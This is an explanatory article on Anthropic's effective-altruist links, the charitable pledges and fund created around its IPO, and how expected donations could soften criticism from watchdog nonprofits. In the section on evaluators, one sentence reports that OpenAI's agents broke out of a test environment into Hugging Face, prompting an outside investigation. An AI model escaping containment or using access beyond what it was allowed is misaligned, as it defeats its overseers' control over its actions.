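# Anthropic-linked donations and effective altruist criticism of Anthropic

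## Anthropic, effective altruism and the groups that watch the company

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and give money or choose careers accordingly. The two have been close since Anthropic's founding in 2021. Some of the movement's largest donors provided the company's early capital, and several of its founders and first employees had ties to the movement. Many of the nonprofits that test AI models, report on Anthropic or campaign against it are EA-funded organisations, which get a large part of their budgets from donors or grantmakers connected to EA. These nonprofits may soon also receive money from Anthropic-linked donors, meaning founders, employees, former employees and investors whose donations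 come from Anthropic shares. Does expecting these gifts make EA-funded organisations reluctant to criticise Anthropic?

### The company

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, now chief executive and president, started Anthropic with other former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They wanted to build AI systems that people could rely on, interpret and steer, Tech Brew reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Anthropic had about 40 staff when it announced its second funding round. When it went public in November 2026, it had 5,300 employees and a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

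Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

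### Why effective altruists fund AI safety

Effective altruists try to give where each dollar does the most good. GiveWell, one of the best-known organisations to come out of the movement, researches charities and recommends a few. Its current top choices pay for malaria medicine, bed nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements for children in poor countries. To choose between causes, effective altruists ask how much is at stake (importance), how far extra money could help (tractability), and how few other people are already working on the problem (neglectedness).

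AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, did well by these measures. A system that escaped human control might harm everyone alive, and a decade ago very few people worked on preventing it. The AI news site Transformer wrote in March 2026, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that the field would probably not exist in its present form without that assessment. Alexander Berger, who now runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, joined it more than ten years ago to work on global health and at first doubted its interest in AI. He now thinks its early bets on AI have aged well, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

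People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about the companies that build it. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that useful safety research requires the most capable models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. The campaign group PauseAI US and the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want companies to stop building such models. Both groups come from much the same circles as Anthropic's early backers.

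### Investors, founders and trustees

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Tech Brew reported that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined him. Anthropic (2021) put the total at $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led the next round. Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors, along with Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

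Two of these three EA donors no longer hold their original stakes. FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic and went bankrupt in 2022. Its estate sold the shares in March and June 2024 for a total of more than $1.3 billion, based on figures in crypto.news' *FTX's lost fortune*. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. Their spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally, Pollard reported.

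The personal ties have lasted better. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the early employee Amanda Askell all signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. Transformer speculates that dozens of other employees, perhaps hundreds, have taken the pledge too. It also reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the combined total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

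Holden Karnofsky links Anthropic to effective altruism's main institutions. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic, where he led the development of the February 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is the company's published policy on the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous.

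Both Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated, which led some effective altruists to accuse the company of a lack of candour. People can drift away from a movement, so a pledge from years ago is weak evidence of what its signer believes today. But where the money goes depends less on whether donors call themselves effective altruists than on which charities they know and whose advice they trust, and Transformer expects the movement to have an outsized influence on both.

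The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the one place where the connection has clearly thinned. Anthropic named five trustees in 2023:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had earlier been a managing director of GiveWell
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US and later chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism
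- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center and a former adviser to Open Philanthropy
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute

Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano followed in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Cuéllar left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer, and the vacancy was still open on 21 October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the members on that date as Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Of these four, only Shah has worked for an EA organisation.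 Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

### Who watches Anthropic, and who pays them

Evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or review a developer's safety claims. Two prominent examples are the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in both organisations to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood, which helped carry out what TNW considers the closest thing to an independent audit of the incident, relies on a $36.6 million grant that Coefficient Giving awarded it in November 2025. METR also accepts donations, but not from AI companies or their executives.

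Research groups study AI and its risks but don't necessarily examine any one company's systems from the inside. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI capabilities, takes money from large AI companies. MIRI is also a research group, though its researchers now spend much of their effort arguing for a halt.

Among policy and campaign groups, PauseAI US is the most distant from Anthropic. Its director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organisation because the grantmaker serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore is a disappointed applicant, and a funder may turn down a campaign for many reasons. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who favour AI safety regulation.

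General outlets such as Fortune and the Associated Press cover Anthropic as a business story, while a few specialist publications depend on philanthropy. One of these, Transformer, published one of the fuller accounts of Anthropic's EA ties and is part of the same funding network. It belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and its article on Anthropic's donors disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and that Longview Philanthropy has also given to Tarbell.

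Longview makes grants and advises wealthy donors on giving to AI safety and other causes. Organisations like Longview and Coefficient may say little about Anthropic in public, but they still have considerable influence because their funding decisions determine which critics can pay salaries.

Much of the most detailed commentary comes from individuals posting on the EA Forum and LessWrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, questioned the Trust's real authority and tracked departures from it. Such posts can be written without a grant, but the writers often work at organisations that need grants. Jeff Kaufman, who speculated on the EA Forum in December 2025 about an increase in donations after Anthropic's listing, is a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Sam Anschell, who two months later urged organisations to prepare for the attention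 such money would bring, works at Coefficient Giving.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to its causes since 2014, according to Pollard. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, and it described that half as a one-off surge. These totals include animal welfare and other causes, so they don't show its share of AI safety funding. In October 2025, however, Coefficient acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to enter the field and correct its blind spots. Even before anyone at Anthropic had shares to give away, an AI safety group that lost Coefficient's support had few other places to seek a grant of similar size, and that is still the case.

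Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. A fall in Anthropic's share price would not leave Coefficient without money, and a grantee that offended Anthropic would not thereby offend Coefficient's main funders. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said in an interview that TNW reported.

The separation is real, though it may narrow. Since changing its name, Coefficient has sought other donors, and it runs funds focused on particular causes, including AI safety, for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. These funds are an obvious fit for newly rich Anthropic employees with little spare time. The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, more than ten times what Coefficient has directed in its history.

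### Conflict of interest

A person or group has a conflict of interest when their interests could bias a judgement that others rely on. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one whenever she considers prescribing its product, even if she would have prescribed it anyway. Outsiders can usually establish the conflict from public facts, such as who holds the shares, who paid for the research or who is married to whom. Bias is much harder to establish, because one would have to know what the same person would have concluded with nothing to gain.

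People often address conflicts of interest before there is evidence of bias. When Matheny left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the stated reason was to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, and the announcement did not suggest that his judgement had suffered. The RSP similarly requires outside reviewers of safety claims to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a nonprofit that owns no shares in the company may still hope for donations from people who do. Karnofsky acknowledged this problem in a LessWrong post that Transformer quoted, writing that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the sort of nonprofit that might review the company.

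Money is also only one possible source of bias. Many people at the organisations that watch Anthropic share a worldview with its staff, and often a social circle. An evaluator who believes Anthropic is the most careful AI company may treat it gently even without the prospect of a donation, so mild criticism alone does not show that donations influenced the evaluator. Most of the donations have also not been made yet. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and until then a nonprofit that speaks out mainly risks losing future donations.

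## How Anthropic shares become donations

Anthropic shares can reach charities through the co-founders' pledge, employees' pledges of stock, and the company's new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic adds shares of its own to the employ pledges, and in October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to the fund. At November 2026 prices, each of the three is worth tens of billions of dollars or more. Founders can back out of their pledge, but employees who have signed one apparently cannot. Anthropic has not yet explained how its fund will choose recipients.

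### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The $112 billion they have promised comes to about 1.35 billion shares at the listing price of $83 a share. These figures imply that they own roughly $140 billion of stock in total and would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.

No contract binds the founders to their pledges. In its S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). A company has good reason to word a prospectus cautiously, because investors can sue over broken promises, so the wording is weak evidence about whether the founders mean to give. Their interest in charity is at least longstanding. Pollard reported that Jared Kaplan,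 now Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls discussing which charitable causes could do the most good with Amodei on a car ride when they were doctoral students.

The pledge covers the personal fortunes of seven founders, and nothing made public requires them to give jointly or to the same causes. Some of the money may go to causes far from effective altruism. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

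### Employee pledges and the company match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, in which employees pledge part of their stock to charity and the company adds more shares. Earlier hires could pledge up to half of their stock, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. By early 2025, new hires could pledge only up to a quarter, with Anthropic adding one share for each. People who joined on the older terms kept them.

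Suppose two employees each hold $4 million in stock and pledge the most that Anthropic will match. The earlier hire pledges $2 million, Anthropic adds $6 million, and charities receive $8 million. The later hire pledges $1 million, Anthropic adds $1 million, and charities receive $2 million. The earlier hire's pledge is twice as large, but charities receive four times as much from it and its match.

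The gap is probably wider in practice, since people who join a company early usually receive their stock when it is far cheaper. Much of the matched money is therefore likely to come from Anthropic's early employees, among whom ties to effective altruism were most common.

One employee has described their pledge of half their equity as legally binding. They also expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet had an opportunity to sell any of it. Such a pledge is much firmer than the founders' pledge, because an employee who later loses interest in charity cannot take the shares back. But the employee committed the stock to charities in general, not to a named organisation, so a nonprofit cannot count on receiving it and has to keep competing for it.

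Many of these shares will pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities. A donor irrevocably gives assets to the account and recommends grants from it later. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. The accounts suit busy people, who can give at once and choose recipients later. They also let donors stay anonymous, and US law doesn't require an account to pay out a minimum each year. An employee could give $8 million in 2027, including the match, and leave all of it in the account for a decade.

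The employee chooses, or at least recommends, where the pledged shares go. A match normally goes to the same place as the gift it matches, so an early employee may direct four times the value of their own contribution.

The programme matches only gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations, the US tax category that covers most charities. These organisations may not support political candidates and may do only limited lobbying. A nonprofit that tests AI models, carries out research or publishes journalism can qualify, even if it criticises Anthropic. The employee who made the binding pledge later wondered if it had been a mistake, because political gifts might do more good even without the match and the tax relief.

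Charities that receive Anthropic stock gain little say in the company. The match consists of Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two charities that already own Anthropic shares have given their votes to Dario Amodei through two irrevocable proxies filed with the S-1.

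The match costs Anthropic no cash, but it is expensive for shareholders. When the company issues new shares to a charity, each existing share becomes a slightly smaller piece of the company, and the company records the value of the gift as an expense. Shortly before the listing, Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for charitable giving. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* described this expense as a glimpse of the riches about to reach nonprofits. TechCrunch estimated in November that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. Those matching shares would equal about 3.3% of Anthropic's fully diluted share count in June 2026, which includes shares promised but not yet issued.

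If every pledged share receives its full match, the estimate's average match of $2.30 per dollar pledged implies that people on the older 3-to-1 terms pledged about two-thirds of the stock, by value.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed the S-1. The company has contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund. Those shares were worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, more than three times the value of the employees' pledges.

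For every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline, the board may add a further 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83, so the first increase could come at a share price of about $124.50. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105 billion, and another 2%, based on the June share count, would add about $42 billion. The fund would therefore double in value if the share price rose 42% from its level on 23 November and the board agreed to the increase.

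Anthropic chose to make the fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says this allows flexibility in how the company gives, such as making large donations to traditional nonprofits or distributing money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

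Anthropic controls the fund because it wholly owns it, so moving shares into the fund does not yet give them to anyone else. Unlike an American private foundation, the fund has no annual payout requirement. Anthropic has promised to disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months but has set no timetable for grants. Until it discloses more, applicants cannot know who will decide on grants or by what criteria.

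A grant from this fund would also be a clearer conflict of interest for groups that watch Anthropic than a gift from an employee would be, because the money would come from the company itself. Employees give away their own stock and may disagree with Anthropic about who deserves it.

Anthropic has made other commitments that do not depend on the fund. In November it promised $50 million to nonprofits in the Bay Area, to be paid through a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation runs, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on employment, and $150 million to a fellowship called Claude Corps, in which people starting their careers help nonprofits use AI. Its political donations to Public First Action reached $40 million in 2026. None of this spending is aimed at the organisations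 that evaluate or criticise Anthropic.

### The $156 billion estimate

TechCrunch put the value of Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $156 billion on 19 November, the first day of trading. It added up the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company match, valuing shares at roughly $95 each. It left out the founders' pledge, the least certain of the commitments.

All three parts consist of stock, about 1.65 billion shares in total, so a change of one dollar in the share price moves the estimate by about $1.6 billion. The price moved a good deal more than that in the first three days. Trading opened at $111.50, and the stock closed at $97.17 on the first day, $88.91 on the second and $87.64 on the third. Recalculating TechCrunch's estimate at several prices gives these values:

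| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employee pledges | Company match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (listing price) | $70bn | $20bn | $46bn | $136bn |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $74bn | $21bn | $49bn | $144bn |
| About $95 (TechCrunch's estimate) | $80bn | $23bn | $53bn | $156bn |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $94bn | $27bn | $62bn | $183bn |

At the price on 23 November, the founders' pledge would add about $118 billion, bringing the total to about $262 billion. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to TechCrunch.

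These totals are all paper values. To turn the 1.65 billion shares into cash, charities and the fund would have to sell more stock than Anthropic sold in its listing, the largest ever. Selling that much could push the price down unless the sales were spread over years. The total also combines the charities' holdings with those of a fund that Anthropic still owns, and the fund accounts for more than half.

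### When the shares can move

Donors received little money from the listing itself. Of the 980 million shares that Anthropic (2026) priced on 18 November, only 23.6 million came from existing shareholders, who received just under $2 billion before fees. The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares from the company, bringing the final total to 1.127 billion, according to the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Before the listing, some employees had a chance to sell shares in a staff sale for which buyers had arranged about $6 billion.

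Most other insiders must wait for their lockup to end. A lockup is an agreement not to sell or transfer most of one's shares for a set period after a listing, and it prevents a flood of sales from depressing the price. It holds up gifts of stock as well as sales. The main dates are:

- **18 November 2026:** the date of the prospectus, from which the founders' lockup runs
- **Spring 2027:** the lockup ends for most holders, after 180 days at the latest (about 17 May) and possibly sooner, once Anthropic has reported its first-quarter results
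- **Around the same time:** some of the founders' shares become eligible for release
- **18 November 2027:** the founders' lockup ends in full, unless Anthropic's third-quarter results release the shares earlier

Because of these dates, many nonprofits are waiting in late 2026 to learn whether they will receive a large grant. According to news reports, Anthropic's employees have pledged $23 billion and the company will more than triple that amount. But hardly any of the shares can change hands before spring 2027, and most donors have not announced whom they will support. Until the donors choose, each of these nonprofits has reason to stay on good terms with people at Anthropic.

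### How much staff will give, and how soon

Forecasts of Anthropic-linked giving have mostly been too low. Early in 2025, when the company was raising money at a valuation of about $60 billion, one participant in an online discussion among effective altruists estimated the giving at $90 million a year, or $360 million a year with a 3-to-1 match on all of it. They assumed that founders and employees owned 30% of the company, that half of this stock had vested (was fully theirs), and that a fifth of the owners would donate a fifth of their equity over four years. Another participant thought the assumptions about donors were very optimistic.

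By the time of the listing, Anthropic was worth 25 times as much. Scaling the estimate by the same factor gives about $9 billion over four years before any match. Employees have pledged more than twice that by TechCrunch's figure, which excludes the founders. The "very optimistic" guess was that a fifth of owners would donate, but about half of the staff have signed up.

Several people who know philanthropy well, however, doubt that the pledged money will reach charities quickly. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, said that spending charitable money well is hard and does not follow automatically from having it. Others worry that people at Anthropic are too busy to research charities, or that sudden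 wealth will make them less generous than they planned to be. The binding pledges guard against a loss of generosity but not against delay, particularly when the money is in a donor-advised fund.

There are also reasons to expect the donations to come quickly. Many people at Anthropic believe that AI will transform the world within a few years, so they think a gift in 2027 would be far more useful than one in 2040. Soskis thinks that this sense of AI's danger and promise should make AI donors act more urgently than earlier generations of rich people. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, also expects them to give sooner, and says that people who work in AI are already giving. Daffy makes its money from donors, so Nash has an interest in sounding confident, but he also knows more than most people about what donors do.

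The most widely quoted forecast covers the whole industry and every cause, from universities to food banks. In a May 2026 blog post, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, or about 6% of what Americans gave in 2025. Pollard called the calculation "napkin math", and the figure reflects what people have said they will give, which may differ from what they end up giving.

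### What could reach AI safety groups

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much Anthropic-linked money will go to AI safety, let alone to the organisations that evaluate, report on or campaign about the company. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* gives the closest estimate, but it also covers OpenAI and other companies. AI safety would get only part of those tens of billions, because effective altruists also fund malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals.

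The $156 billion total is also a poor guide to how much money might reach the groups that watch Anthropic. Anthropic has talked most about using the Public Benefit Fund to help workers, and has said nothing about using it to fund outside scrutiny of AI companies. The founders have not said which causes they will support. Employee pledges and the match, together worth about $70 billion at the price on 23 November, are therefore the most likely source of money for these groups.

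Even a small part of that would change the field. One per cent of $70 billion is $700 million, about nineteen times the grant Redwood Research relies on. Ten per cent would be $7 billion, more than three times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on all its causes in 2026. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why a director of a small nonprofit might care about the goodwill of Anthropic's staff even if they think AI safety is unlikely to be most donors' first choice.

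Competition for the money will be strong. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many effective altruists, calls these donations a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects substantial new support for animal advocacy. AI safety has an advantage because Anthropic's staff already know the subject and often the people in it. That familiarity may matter more to donors who have little time, and it also means the donors will have read what applicants wrote about Anthropic.

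### Giving before the money arrives

Some effective altruists have responded to the prospect of Anthropic money by giving more of their own money sooner. The argument for doing this spread in December 2025. For example, a charity might expect $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor who splits $200,000 evenly between the two years brings its budgets to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. Giving it all this year makes them $1.2 million and $10 million, which is 9% more this year and 1% less next year. A charity can usually do more with the larger proportional increase, especially if it spends the money on hiring and training people who can put the later money to use.

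The case for giving early depended on the Anthropic-linked donations arriving. Anthropic might have failed, its listing might have taken years, or its staff might have favoured other causes. Some effective altruists remembered how heavily the movement had relied on FTX's money before the exchange collapsed. Others objected that large funders such as Coefficient Giving could foresee the same donations and should already have moved spending forward, leaving small donors less to gain by giving early.

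The listing came before June 2027, the median forecast on one prediction market. Most shares are locked until spring, so there is still time to give before the staff do. The share price and the donors' choices remain uncertain.

Large organisations have begun to act on the same expectation. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, and its announcement referred to "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, secured investment to stockpile cheap handsets so it could reach many more people if donations surged. Its president, Nick Allardice, said he was cautiously optimistic. Shorb says that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he sees a large role for mid-sized donors.

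The case for donating soon is weakest for organisations that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support. A donor who favours PauseAI US, which wants companies to stop building more powerful models, has little reason to expect Anthropic employees to give it $10 million next year. Such a group will be about as short of other donations after the lockups end as it is now.

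## How an expected gift could weaken criticism

A gift of shares can influence a nonprofit as soon as its director begins to hope for it. In a 2025 comment under the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, one reader wrote that effective altruism as a whole had a conflict of interest. Effective altruists believed that their allies owned perhaps $5 billion to $30 billion or more of Anthropic stock, and hoped those allies would spend it on the movement's goals. The reader thought this might lead people to go easy on Anthropic, to be especially hard on OpenAI, or to favour Anthropic in their policy proposals.

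Since then, people inside and outside the movement have described several ways in which expected donations could weaken criticism of the company. They differ in whose behaviour changes:

| Pathway | Who acts | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Nonprofits hoping for gifts | They withhold or soften criticism they believe | Drafts that lost criticism after someone mentioned donors |
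| Donor selection | Donors | Groups they agree with grow faster than others | Critics' budgets falling behind those of similar groups for years |
| Grantmaker caution | Grantmakers and advisers | They stop recommending critics, even to clients with no Anthropic shares | Critics that a grantmaker rated highly but did not recommend |
| Biased judgement | Donors and Anthropic staff | They come to believe what suits the company | Views that differ between shareholders and otherwise similar people |
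| Lost credibility | Outsiders | They discount a group's work, honest or not | Readers or policymakers who dismiss findings because of who paid |

### Self-censorship

In December 2025 an effective altruist warned that most people hesitate to "bite the hand that feeds them", and that nonprofits might feel the same about donors they only expect to have. For example, people might stop writing in support of a pause in AI development to avoid irritating the new funders.

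In a hypothetical example, a nonprofit has an annual budget of $5 million and expects $2 million of it to come from Anthropic-linked donors. Its researchers have written a critical report about Anthropic. No donor has said anything, but the director thinks publishing the report would lower the chance of receiving the $2 million from, say, 90% to 80%. The expected loss is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000 a year. That is 4% of the budget, perhaps the cost of one researcher.

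Many directors would accept that loss to publish something important. A report showing that a model was dangerous might be worth far more than $200,000 to a group that exists to prevent such dangers. Smaller criticisms are easier to lose, because a paragraph about a misleading chart could annoy donors almost as much as a serious finding, and the director gives up little by cutting it. A funder who likes tough scrutiny could also offset the loss. If publishing the report raised the chance of a separate $500,000 grant by 40 percentage points, the group would expect to gain $200,000 and break even.

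The 10 percentage points is the least certain number in the example because the director has to guess it. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen explained why such guesses lead to caution, using the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as his example. A writer might publish a post that upsets a staff member there, who silently holds a grudge and later declines to fund the writer. Gooen reasoned that because the writer would never find out, it makes sense to be extra careful. He added that this was one reason his own comments on the subject were unusually careful and long. He was writing about a different funder, but his is a rare first-hand account of the effect.

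Mistaken fears of losing a grant can also persist, because a nonprofit that stays quiet and gets its grant cannot tell whether it would still have got it after criticizing Anthropic. Anthropic-linked donors could therefore deter criticism that they would have been glad to read.

Having many donors should make this less of a problem, provided they decide separately. Thousands of Anthropic employees have pledged shares, and they don't all think alike, so a report that offends some of them may impress others. Suppose the invented group's $2 million comes from 40 people giving $50,000 each, and the report drives away four of them. The group loses $200,000, the same as the expected loss before, but it no longer risks losing all $2 million. If busy donors rely on the same adviser or colleague to judge groups, though, they may all leave together.

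Nonprofits already seem to be courting these donors. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) wrote that he heard about the coming money every day, and that many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. Courting a donor is normal fundraising and doesn't show that anyone has dropped a criticism, but it does mean that people are thinking about the donor's opinion.

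Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that some prominent figures in AI safety broke openly with the company in the months before its listing, when the prospect of donations was greater than ever. One of them was Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These cases show that expected money does not silence the whole field, but it could still silence the people who expect the most of it. Counting the critics who spoke does not show how many others held back.

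### Donor selection

Criticism could also become rarer without anyone censoring themselves, if donors support groups they agree with. An essay that circulated among effective altruists in March 2026 contains the fullest version of this argument. The essayist argues that effective altruists' concern about AI led many of them to take jobs at AI companies, and that those who grew rich there will now donate to organisations that evaluate their employers.

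The essayist expects the money to favour work compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, such as evaluations that feed into the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, research that improves its products, and proposals for governing AI that make its approach look legitimate. Groups that want Anthropic to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority would get little. This could happen without anyone putting pressure on a nonprofit or even noticing the pattern.

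For example, a field might have two groups that each spend $5 million a year, only one of which criticises Anthropic. If Anthropic-linked donors start giving the other group $5 million a year, the critic's share of the field's spending falls from a half to a third, even though its budget and what its staff write haven't changed. A journalist or legislator who asks experts in the field for their views will then hear less criticism.

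This argument requires donors to lean the same way on average. The essayist acknowledges that Anthropic's thousands of employees hold diverse views and that some may give to groups like PauseAI, but thinks they have enough in common to shape the field because they share sources of information, friends, advisers, and a financial interest in the company. A reader of the essay added that most people already think well of Anthropic when they join.

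The limited evidence on how AI workers give is mixed. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that political donations from OpenAI's staff went against their leaders' side and supported the side Anthropic favoured, so employees don't always give in their employer's interest. But supporting more regulation of an industry is much milder than funding a campaign to halt your own company's main work. A few Anthropic employees may be willing to go that far. Several have signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

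A community may fund what it believes in. A donor who cares about malaria doesn't owe money to people who oppose bed nets, and an Anthropic engineer who thinks a pause would be harmful has no duty to finance one. This is a good defence of the individual donor, but when a field has grown around its donors' opinions, people trying to learn what experts think can mistake the result for agreement. The defence also assumes that donors would hold the same beliefs if they worked somewhere else and owned no shares.

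### Grantmakers with several clients

The December 2025 warning also described how Anthropic-linked donors could affect grants made with other people's money. Many grantmakers serve several donors, and money given for one purpose can free up money for another. Effective altruists call this "funging", from "fungible".

An imaginary adviser has two clients, a retired banker and an Anthropic engineer, who can each give $5 million. The adviser would like to fund $5 million of safety research and a $5 million campaign to pause AI development, and thinks the research is slightly more important. With only the banker as a client, the adviser would fund the research and the campaign would get nothing. If the engineer pays for the research, the banker's money can go to the campaign. The campaign gets none of the engineer's money, but would not have been funded without it. An engineer who realised this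 might take the $5 million elsewhere. To avoid that, the adviser might never mention the campaign to the banker.

A critical group could lose money this way even if it had never wanted any from Anthropic's staff, and it would struggle to find out. Holly Elmore has made roughly this accusation, complaining that Coefficient Giving refused to fund PauseAI US for Anthropic's sake. An outsider cannot easily check it, because a rejection meant to please another client looks the same as a rejection on the merits. The grantmaker's own records would be more informative, especially if they showed that its staff had rated a critic above groups it went on to fund.

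Grantmakers already adjust to their largest donors in ways unrelated to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) told applicants it would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up the limited attention of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. For a time, Good Ventures would consider only a narrow range of AI policy work aimed at conservatives, and Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other funders.

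That precedent is partly reassuring. A grantmaker whose main client dislikes a project can refer it to another client who might fund it, as long as the grantmaker does not mind the main client knowing. Coefficient's main clients are still Moskovitz and Tuna, so one Anthropic engineer would have little leverage. An adviser who got most of their business from newly rich Anthropic staff would have much more to lose.

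### What shares and colleagues do to judgement

Donors might also give in ways critics consider bad because they have sincerely come to believe that Anthropic deserves little criticism. Pledging shares to charity does not remove the financial interest behind such a belief. The hypothetical earlier hire in the account of the company match keeps $2 million in stock while $8 million goes to charity. If the share price falls by 10%, the employee's stock loses $200,000 and the charities lose $800,000. An employee who cares about those charities therefore has more reason to worry about the share price than their own stock alone would give them.

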